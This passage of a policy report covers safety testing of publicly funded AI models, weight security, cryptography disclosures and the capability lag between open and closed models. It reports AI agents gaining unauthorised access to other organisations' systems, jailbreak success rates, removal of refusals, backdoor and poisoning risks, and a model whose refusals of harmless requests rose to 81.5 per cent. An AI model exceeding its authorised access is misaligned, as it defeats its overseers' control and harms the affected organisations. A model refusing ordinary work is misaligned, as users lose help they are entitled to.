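| Llama 3.3, 70 billion (Meta) | 39.2% | 57.1% |

The companies' models had both the highest and the lowest refusal rates, so these figures do not show that public builders are more or less careful than companies that publish weights. The smaller Apertus model complied with only 1.3 per cent of direct harmful requests but with 31.5 per cent of those that used a jailbreak. Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment".

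Refusal training also made the smaller model refuse too often. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, its refusal rate rose from 3.6 per cent before the final stages of training to 81.5 per cent after them. Some of the prompts do deserve a refusal, but ordinary users of a model this cautious have a reason to download an abliterated copy, which has had its refusal behaviour removed.

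Outsiders could not read about most of this testing before the weights were released on 24 July 2026. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, announced the release in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) and promised a technical report within weeks. The report came out in October and covers the tests in unusual detail, although the team keeps its manual test criteria private because they could help an attacker, and shares the full review only on request. The weights were already public by then, so any mistake that a reader found could not have been undone.

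### Apertus's first year and its cyber uses

Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred derivative versions. The canton of Ticino is moving to Apertus to translate administrative documents, some of which are too sensitive to send to a foreign company. AI Singapore has adapted the model for South-East Asian languages.

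Some early users called the first version of Apertus unusable. Liip, a Zurich agency, found version 1.5 better but has not yet used it in a client's project because too many of its answers go beyond the sources it is given. An engineer at Artificialy, which uses the model, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how much of Switzerland's public computing power Apertus should use.

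The builders have little idea how most of those four million copies are used. Downloaders must accept an acceptable-use policy, but nobody can check whether they follow it. The nonprofit Current AI has built a chatbot on Apertus, and EPFL neither operates it nor manages its users' data (Petersen, *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*). The researchers get some feedback through the privacy company Proton, whose users can choose to share it (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). This feedback may help improve the model, but it is unlikely to come from criminals.

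In October 2026 a public debate began about whether Apertus would help hackers or defenders more. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, writes that open models could help defenders keep up with faster and more autonomous attacks, but that criminals could use the same abilities. In May, *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), from the Swiss cyber security agency NCSC, had described the scale of autonomous attacks as unclear but said that AI undoubtedly makes hackers' work much easier. In November the government received its first reports of successful attacks on Swiss companies by people using AI agents, according to Netzwoche's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten erreichen die Schweiz* (2026).

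Orange Cyberdefense, a security company that tested Apertus before release, found it of limited use for hacking and much weaker than other common open-weight models. It also failed too often at producing the strictly formatted output that automated attacks need. A competent criminal would download a more capable model, so the marginal risk of Apertus 1.5 is close to zero. For the same reasons, it will not help defenders much if they need an agent, but a hospital or a ministry could still use it to sort through private security records without sending them abroad.

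The answer may change with the next version, Apertus 2.0, which is due in 2027 according to the official roadmap. The current model is weak at multi-step tasks, which is one of the faults its users most want fixed. Fixing it would make the model more useful to both sides, and the hacking test would matter much more than it did in July.

### Evo 2 and other biological models

Evo 2 is trained to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word. It can estimate which mutations will damage a gene, and it can write new sequences. The same abilities might help someone make a human virus more dangerous. Because Arc intended to publish the weights, it added a safeguard before training by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, animals and plants). It kept the genomes of viruses that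 infect bacteria.

Arc then checked whether the omission had worked. The finished model was bad at predicting the DNA of human viruses, and its predictions of how mutations would affect their proteins were close to chance. The omission also left the model of little use for designing vaccines or studying the next flu strain. Anyone who wants those abilities, including researchers, can find the missing genomes in public databases. Outside researchers later found that further training can restore some of what Arc had left out.

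Few builders of biological models have done even this much. In a survey published in January 2025, Epoch AI catalogued about 370 such models from the research literature and found signs of safeguards in the developers' publications for 3 per cent of them, or about eleven. The survey counted only safeguards that developers had written about, and it did not assess whether they worked.

Many biological models do things like predicting how a protein folds or sorting cells by type, and most of these need no safeguard, so the figure doesn't mean that the builders of the other 97 per cent were careless. A later index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two British research organisations, also assessed danger. It put 13 of 57 leading biological tools in its highest category of concern, and eight of those 13 were fully open. Public and nonprofit researchers build many of these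 tools.

### Company frameworks and the power to stop a release

The leading AI companies have more formal rules than any of the three builders. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. In these frameworks, each company names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and describes what it will do if tests show that a model has reached one or can't rule it out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. Companies usually publish the test results in a system card, a long document released with the model.

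Most of these commitments are voluntary, and the company that wrote the rules also decides whether it has met them. The best recent evidence that they can affect a release is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. Internal tests showed that the model did not fully meet the company's safety and alignment requirements, according to ICTjournal's *OpenAI renonce au lancement de son nouveau modèle d'IA* (2026). OpenAI gave up income from a finished product while its competitors were releasing theirs.

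The events leading up to that decision are less flattering. Earlier in the summer, another OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, the platform that hosts most open models. ICTjournal's *OpenAI durcit ses exigences de sécurité pour son nouveau modèle* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened security around Astra because it thought the model might be able to find and exploit serious software flaws by itself. The company also temporarily slowed the scaling-up of its most advanced models, according to ICTjournal's *OpenAI ralentit certains entraînements de ses modèles face au risque cyber (update)* (2026). ICTjournal's *Les agents IA incontrôlés d’OpenAI font de nouvelles vagues (update)* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, was searching some 50 petabytes of data for more, and had parted with three safety researchers.

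OpenAI had a strong process and a serious failure within a few months of each other. The three nonprofit and public builders have not caused an incident like this, but none of their models has been capable of one. Shelving GPT-6.1 did not address the dangers of using such models internally, and OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

At Apertus, the lead for safety and security writes a recommendation on each candidate, which goes with the full manual review to whoever decides on release. Xu and colleagues say that a single risk can block a release if it is both likely and severe. They do not set thresholds like those the companies publish, and several of the decisions they describe rest on comparison with existing models. For example, the testers found that Apertus 1.5 did not reliably correct harmful health advice in Serbian, but they let the release go ahead because the model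 did better overall than other common open models. This marginal-risk reasoning is sensible for a model that trails the field, but it would give no guidance to a builder whose model was the first to do something dangerous.

No outside body had a veto over Apertus, OLMo or Evo 2, and OpenAI's decision was also its own.

### Low care and low capability

Public builders publish weights with refusals that anyone can remove, but this does not make them reckless. Nor does it prove them trustworthy that millions of people have downloaded their models and nothing terrible has happened, because a weak model would have produced the same result with no testing.

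A careful builder investigates possible dangers and would act on bad results. Apertus does the first well for its size. The team tested copies of its models with the refusals removed, brought in government laboratories, and reported results that make the model look bad. OLMo's published safety work is thinner and mostly covers whether the model refuses harmful requests, so it gives little evidence of what the model could do without those refusals. Ai2 may have judged that a small model did not warrant more, and for OLMo 3 that was probably right.

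There is almost no evidence on the second count for language models, because no public builder has yet had one that it had good reason to withhold. Arc came closest to that choice with a model that was strong in a dangerous field. It gave up part of the model's scientific value to make it safer and published everything else. Arc showed some care in doing this, but whether it was enough depends on how hard the lost ability is to restore.

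A public builder could settle much of this doubt in advance by writing down which test results would stop it from publishing its model. Such a promise is easy to make while the model is weak, and outsiders could hold the builder to it later.

### Incentives without revenue

A university can delay a model by three months without losing customers. This advantage is the main reason supporters of public AI expect it to be more cautious. Openness also helps researchers in ways a company's system card does not. Ai2 and the Swiss team publish intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so anyone can study when an unsafe behaviour first appears.

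Academics are under pressure to publish, and their funders often require it. The NSF and Nvidia are funding Ai2 specifically to build open models, so if Ai2 withheld one, it would fail to deliver what they funded. A company that shelves a model loses income but doesn't break a promise to its funders.

National prestige adds to the pressure to release new models. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) presents the model as a step towards "sovereign" AI infrastructure and promises regular, steadily more capable updates. A government that has told voters about its national model will not want to explain why it is withholding the next version. Apertus's builders at least lack the most dangerous reason to hurry, because they are not trying to match the private frontier.

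Funding also comes in fixed amounts, often for a few years. The Swiss team shared its machine with other scientists, and for about two weeks another project needed all of it. With a fixed allocation, every GPU hour spent on testing is one less for improving the model. The team had also planned to run a benchmark of how the model behaves as a companion to lonely users, but did not finish the work in time and released the model without it. That benchmark is unrelated to catastrophic risk, but its omission shows that deadlines can limit testing even in a project without shareholders. When a grant runs out, the people who understood the model may leave, and nobody is then paid to deal with flaws found later.

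A public builder probably feels less pressure than a company to release a model early, but more pressure to release it openly. Neither pressure matters much for a weak model. For a dangerous model, the pressure to release openly would be worse, because a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but no one can recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Whether a state must build models to judge them

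Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to train frontier models partly so that it can understand them. Britain has taken a cheaper approach with its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests other developers' models but does not build frontier models. In 2025 AISI had about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the national AI computers. By the end of that year it had tested over 30 models. The £750 million that Britain plans to spend on one new supercomputer would fund AISI at that budget for about eleven years.

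The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST and has been much smaller. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, less than a sixth of AISI's budget.

How much these bodies can learn depends on the access companies give them. In September 2025, OpenAI described its work with both AISI and CAISI. AISI had access to versions of OpenAI's systems with some safeguards switched off and to internal details of how the safeguards worked, and it reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. CAISI found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that would have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was working in, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Neither body needed its own frontier model for this work, but the access was voluntary and a company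 could withdraw it.

Evaluators don't depend on the developer for access when a model's weights are open. In 2025, CAISI downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them without asking permission. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Evaluators can also fine-tune a downloaded model to see what it could do if someone modified it to cause harm, but by then anyone else can download the model too.

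Some experience of training models helps evaluators, because fine-tuning a model for harm or looking for a hidden loyalty requires knowing how training works and what can go wrong in it. A state can develop people with this knowledge through a modest project. Apertus gave the Spiez Laboratory and the Swiss army's cyber researchers a model to practise on, including stripped copies, and cost far less than a frontier laboratory would. But a modest project cannot give evaluators access to the strongest models inside companies. A legal right to inspect those models would probably improve a government's judgement more than building a national model several years behind them.

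### Rules that miss public builders

American laws on frontier AI mostly apply to rich developers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers of these models with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also exempted accredited universities for their academic research.

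None of the three builders comes close to these thresholds. By the usual estimate, training the larger Apertus 1.5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in all, a fourteenth of California's figure, and training Evo 2 took a fiftieth. Lawmakers reasonably set the revenue limit to spare start-ups excessive paperwork, but revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its models. A nonprofit could spend a billion dollars of donated money on a frontier model and have hardly any revenue. A federal laboratory would probably not be covered either, because American states generally cannot regulate the federal government.

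The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce serious risks even if the weights are open. Apertus 1.5 has used about 70 per cent of that amount so far, training on 17 trillion tokens. A model of the same size would cross the threshold at 24 trillion tokens, so the next version could be the first from a public university to fall under these rules. Apertus's Swiss team already publishes transparency and copyright documents under the EU's voluntary code of practice.

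The US government's review of new frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight models by American companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the review is supposed to be voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish its framework. The exemption therefore changes no legal duty, but government testers would see closed models before release and miss the open ones, which nobody can recall once they are released. If the exemption is meant to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, nonprofits such as Ai2 would benefit too.

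President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have suited biological models better because it set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2 used about twenty times the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc released the model.

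## The security that model weights and dangerous findings need

A builder that withholds a dangerous model still has to protect it from theft. A stolen model is as dangerous as a published one, and the people who have to defend against it get no warning. The builder may not notice the theft. RAND, an American research organisation, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most advanced intruders, such as state hackers, stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

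A stolen model probably reaches fewer people than a published one, at least at first. A foreign intelligence service would want to keep it secret, but a criminal might sell it or post it online. Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. RAND cites a figure of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and an estimate of less than half a cent for every thousand tokens such a model produces.

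According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta shared a language model with approved researchers, and somebody soon posted it online. A leak today could do more harm. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI planned to initially give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. Someone who stole the weights could bypass that restriction.

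### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It also set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the table gives examples of what each one adds.

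| Level | Attackers it should stop | Staff | Hardware and buildings | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | A cloud provider's ordinary data centre | Access controls and a log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Qualified security staff available at all times | Guarded data centres, with weights only on servers | Hardware security keys for sensitive work |
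| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | A programme to detect insider threats | Devices reserved for the weights, and frequent sweeps for intruders | Only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Specialised hardware on every outside connection |
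| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material | A network with no link to the outside world | Supervision of everyone, without exception |

SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight, because a strong attacker may already know a way through several of them. Spending on one kind of defence also does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

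One advantage weights have over most secrets is that the file is very large. Suppose it takes up 2 terabytes, and the hardware limits outgoing data to 40 gigabytes a day, enough for about ten billion tokens of text. A thief would need 50 days to copy the file, even using the whole allowance and leaving none for customers. The limit is less useful for a very popular service, which may send out as much data in a day or two as the file contains. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

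They disagreed even more about how to stop the strongest states. A few thought SL3 measures would be enough, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to a few tens of people. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

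### What the leading companies have reached

Companies rarely say which level they meet. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5, which AI Frontiers quoted in 2025, describes the model as "aligned with RAND SL2". SL2 doesn't cover threats from employees, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that lets researchers keep weights on their laptops fails even SL2, and researchers at AI companies sometimes still do this, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI.

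A specialist group has since worked with frontier laboratories and government partners to develop *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out detailed controls for the highest level and acknowledges that some depart significantly from current practice. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposes a national effort to reach that level. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but did not say to what level. A reasonable guess is that the leading companies are between SL2 and SL3, which would leave them exposed to the intelligence services of major powers.

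The known incidents are consistent with that guess but do not prove it. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker gained access to OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

RAND's levels cover only people trying to steal the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. A builder of very capable models therefore also needs to control what the models do from inside its network, and guarding the data centre does little to help with that.

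### A university centre, a company and a classified laboratory

Publicly funded models mostly come from university computing centres, which have a worse security record than the companies. In May 2020, intruders broke into research supercomputers in several European countries. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) calls these the most egregious breaches of such systems and says they seriously affected Covid research. Data Center Dynamics lists Jülich in Germany and CSCS in Switzerland among the affected centres. Jülich now runs JUPITER, and the Swiss team trained Apertus at CSCS.

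In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) describes leading the University of Bath's response to the attack. Bath's machine had 400 users, half of them students. Many supercomputer users held accounts at several centres, and the intruders probably reached Bath through another centre. The university had no plan for a security incident on its supercomputer, and the manager was on leave. Staff updated the machine only about once a year, because letting running jobs finish could take a week or more.

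Warnings also spread poorly. Edinburgh, which ran the national supercomputer, heard about the attack from the machine's manufacturer, whose German office had heard from Jülich. Bath's machine was offline for nine days. According to press reports, the attackers wanted free computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but Davenport suspects this was a cover for something else. Six years later, specialists without access to classified information still do not know how the intruders did it.

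Bath did not allow sensitive data on its supercomputer, so the intruders probably found little worth stealing. The unpublished weights of a dangerous model would have been a much greater loss. Centres have improved their security since then, and Bath's newer machine is easier to update, but universities remain attractive targets. *Understanding Cyber Threats Against the Universities, Colleges, and Schools* (2023) lists a campaign in September 2020 that stole login details and valuable research from several British universities, including Bristol and Cambridge, which now host Britain's main public AI machines.

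A classified national laboratory can offer far more protection. Its staff hold security clearances, and it keeps its most sensitive work on isolated networks. RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret material. Such a laboratory can still fail. RAND includes several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2017, hackers published tools stolen from the National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Security clearances also cannot rule out betrayal by an insider, as the history of pathogen laboratories shows.

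The table compares the three settings. Its security levels are rough judgements based on these incidents and RAND's criteria, since no public audit covers all three.

| | University computing centre | Frontier company | Classified laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Hundreds of researchers and students | Employees, and customers through an app | Staff with clearances |
| Link to the outside | Remote logins from many institutions | An online service for millions of people | None for the most sensitive work |
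| Probable level | SL1 to SL2 | SL2 to SL3 | About SL4 |
| Cost of greater security | Less sharing and collaboration | Slower development and harder recruitment | Little left to give up, since the work is already secret |

### Security against openness

Protecting a dangerous model would conflict with much of how a university works. At SL3, the university would need devices reserved for the weights, but the national compute programmes exist to share their machines among hundreds of projects. It would have to keep most of its researchers away from the weights, including doctoral students whose theses might depend on them. If it required security clearances, it would also lose many foreign staff.

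Publication causes a further problem, because the knowledge of how to make a model can leak as well as the model itself. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier scheme to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These are harder to lock up than a file of weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can reveal one in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. RAND found 44 routes by which insights could leak, and warns that some leaks could make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. Academics share such insights deliberately, at conferences and in papers. Almost all of this sharing is harmless and benefits the rest of science, but a public laboratory at the frontier would have to decide which of its methods to keep secret.

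High security is also expensive. According to AI Frontiers, SL5 would cost too much for any single company, and isolated networks would slow research and put off the best staff. A nonprofit with a fixed grant would find SL5 even harder to afford. States sharing a laboratory would also have to agree on whom to trust. SL4 includes vetting investors, so the European Future AI Initiative would have to vet its private backers as well as staff from at least seven countries.

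The SL5 standard adds requirements to an existing catalogue of controls from NIST, the American standards agency, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue would have less to change. A national laboratory might therefore reach high security sooner than a start-up or a university, but it would probably lack much of the public accountability that Sitaraman and Pascal want from public AI.

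### When a builder publishes its weights

Weight security doesn't matter for a model whose weights are already public. RAND leaves such models out of its study because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. The builders of Apertus, OLMo and Evo 2 can save the money they would have spent on weight security, and they lose little by doing so because their language models trail the frontier.

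Security still matters before publication. Suppose a university's final tests show that its new model can give serious help with a biological weapon. The university can decide not to publish, but the weights have been on a shared machine for months, and copies may be on several researchers' computers. Someone outside the university could already have one. A builder has to secure a model before it knows whether the model is dangerous, and a builder that has always published its models has had no reason to learn how. This weakens the assurance that a public builder could simply withhold a model that failed its tests.

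Publishing also does not prevent tampering. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends a separate set of security levels to stop anyone from planting backdoors or secret loyalties in a model during its development. AI Frontiers describes a 2023 experiment in which as few as 100 corrupted training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. If somebody planted a backdoor in a popular open model, every downloaded copy would contain it. Outsiders can search a fully open model's data for anything suspicious, but this is only a partial remedy, because the data run to trillions of tokens and an attacker who altered the weights directly would leave no trace in the training data.

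### The cryptography findings of autumn 2026

A dangerous finding is harder to contain than a model because it may fit on a page. In 2026, AI companies repeatedly had to decide what to do with discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret.

Anthropic published the discoveries that threatened nobody. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November the company also published a quantum attack on some newer kinds of encryption. According to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, using it against today's systems would require quantum computers of "astronomical proportions".

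The companies kept other findings secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

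The American government wanted the companies to go further. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies told officials they had not broken encryption but could plausibly do so with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked for a pause. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story of 7 December, cites unnamed sources saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic complied. Anthropic had reportedly held back since October.

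The same sources say the NSA is considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

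*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts part of this approach. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, welcomes cooperation with security agencies. Goldwasser also says researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, so that there is time to assess them and repair systems, but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser therefore argues that a pause would hold back defenders without stopping their adversaries. The joint statement cites this argument with approval and doesn't mention a pause.

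Goldwasser is probably right that other capable laboratories will find weaknesses too, since two companies found some separately within a few months. But a pause could still help for a short time, because each new result gives spies something else to steal while most of the internet still uses the old encryption. The case for continuing is also stronger in cryptography than in many other fields, because defenders who are warned early can switch to replacement standards that already exist. Finding a recipe for a new pathogen first would help defenders much less, because they have no such replacement. Even in cryptography, the new standards are only a partial remedy, since a spy who recorded encrypted messages years ago could still read them once the old encryption was broken.

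Giving the NSA the first look is also risky. The agency breaks codes as well as defending them, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for its own use. That secret could then be stolen, as happened with the NSA tools later used in the WannaCry attack. Secrecy also concentrates power. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This may well prevent harm, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials use the power only for safety.

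A public university that made the same discovery would be in a harder position than Anthropic or OpenAI. It might have no isolated machine for the finding and no established contact in government, and its funders might expect publication. A Swiss or European builder would also have to decide which government to tell first. As more builders become capable of such discoveries, the chance that at least one of them makes an error rises, as it does with releases of weights.

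Governments could settle some of this in advance through the terms on which they grant computing time. They could require builders to tell a national cyber security agency about any finding that threatens systems in use, and to delay publishing it. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw commonly give the manufacturer about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Replacing encryption takes years, so findings like these would need a longer delay, and someone other than the code-breakers should decide when the delay ends.

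## What has followed from open-weight releases

Open-weight releases are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a capability spreads widely. They are a poor test of public builders, because private Chinese companies publish most of the strong models. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of key releases with four entries for 2026, all Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K3 and three GLM models from Z.ai. These releases can show what people do with the copies, but they are little evidence of whether a university or a nonprofit would have published such models.

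### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can use that time to prepare, as Toner recommends. Researchers measure the lag by testing an open model, finding the first closed model that did as well, and counting the time between the two releases.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others requiring ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about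 as well on these as the best closed models of four months earlier. The second is a set of simulated computer networks that the model must break into unaided. One of these attacks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

Others have since measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, including one from October in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability and has the most recent figures.

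| Source | What the test covers | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | Leading open models | About 7 months |
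| Epoch AI, May 2026 | An index of general ability | Leading open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | An index of general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | An index of general ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 175 days at release |

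Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag behind closed models is the shortest for any ability it brought. The lag was longer for the many lesser abilities it was also the first open model to offer, because closed models had reached those earlier. After a release, the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

These figures exclude the months a closed model spends inside the company before release, so the full interval between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in an open-weight model is longer.

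Public builders have not affected the lag so far. The first version of Apertus was roughly two years behind the best American models, so its release did not change any of these figures. A public laboratory that reached the frontier and published its weights immediately would cut the lag to zero.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. On AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. It gives this result less weight because it has few test networks of this kind. The networks had no defenders, so neither test shows how the model would do against a company that was monitoring its network.

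The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar problems. If so, the true lag is longer than most of the table suggests.

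SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure the gap over several years. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, an old test can't show any further lead, so the followers seem to catch up. Small samples also add noise. The American evaluators at CAISI estimated Kimi K3's hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and they report a wide margin of error.

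Other considerations point to a shorter lag. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, whereas an attacker with a downloaded copy can spend months improving it, and a lag measured on release day doesn't include those improvements. GLM-5.3 shows how much further training might achieve. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it in longer and more varied task environments. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Anybody with GLM-5.2's weights, enough chips and good engineers could have tried similar training.

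An average across skills can also hide a shorter lag in a dangerous one, and defenders have to plan for whichever dangerous skill arrives first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at and with Anthropic, compares GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. GLM-5.3 came out in August, which would make the lag about four months. Barry's index, if it counts from the same release, matches GLM-5.3 with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may be inclined to see a threat, but both findings could be right, since a model can match the frontier at writing exploits and trail it at everything else.

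### Recorded misuse

The best-documented cases of misuse involve closed models, because the companies that run them can see what customers do. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. In both cases Anthropic could read the attackers' requests, count the victims and close the accounts.

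Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved no malicious user. OpenAI's agents reached other organisations' systems without permission, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents were closer to loss of control than to misuse, and they happened with closed models that their owners were supposed to be supervising.

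There is less evidence about the misuse of open models than of closed ones, and it comes from outsiders. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to generate commands, then ran them on victims' machines. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The malware reached the model through an online service, which left a record of its use. A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran an open-weight OpenAI model, but the program turned out to be an experiment at New York University.

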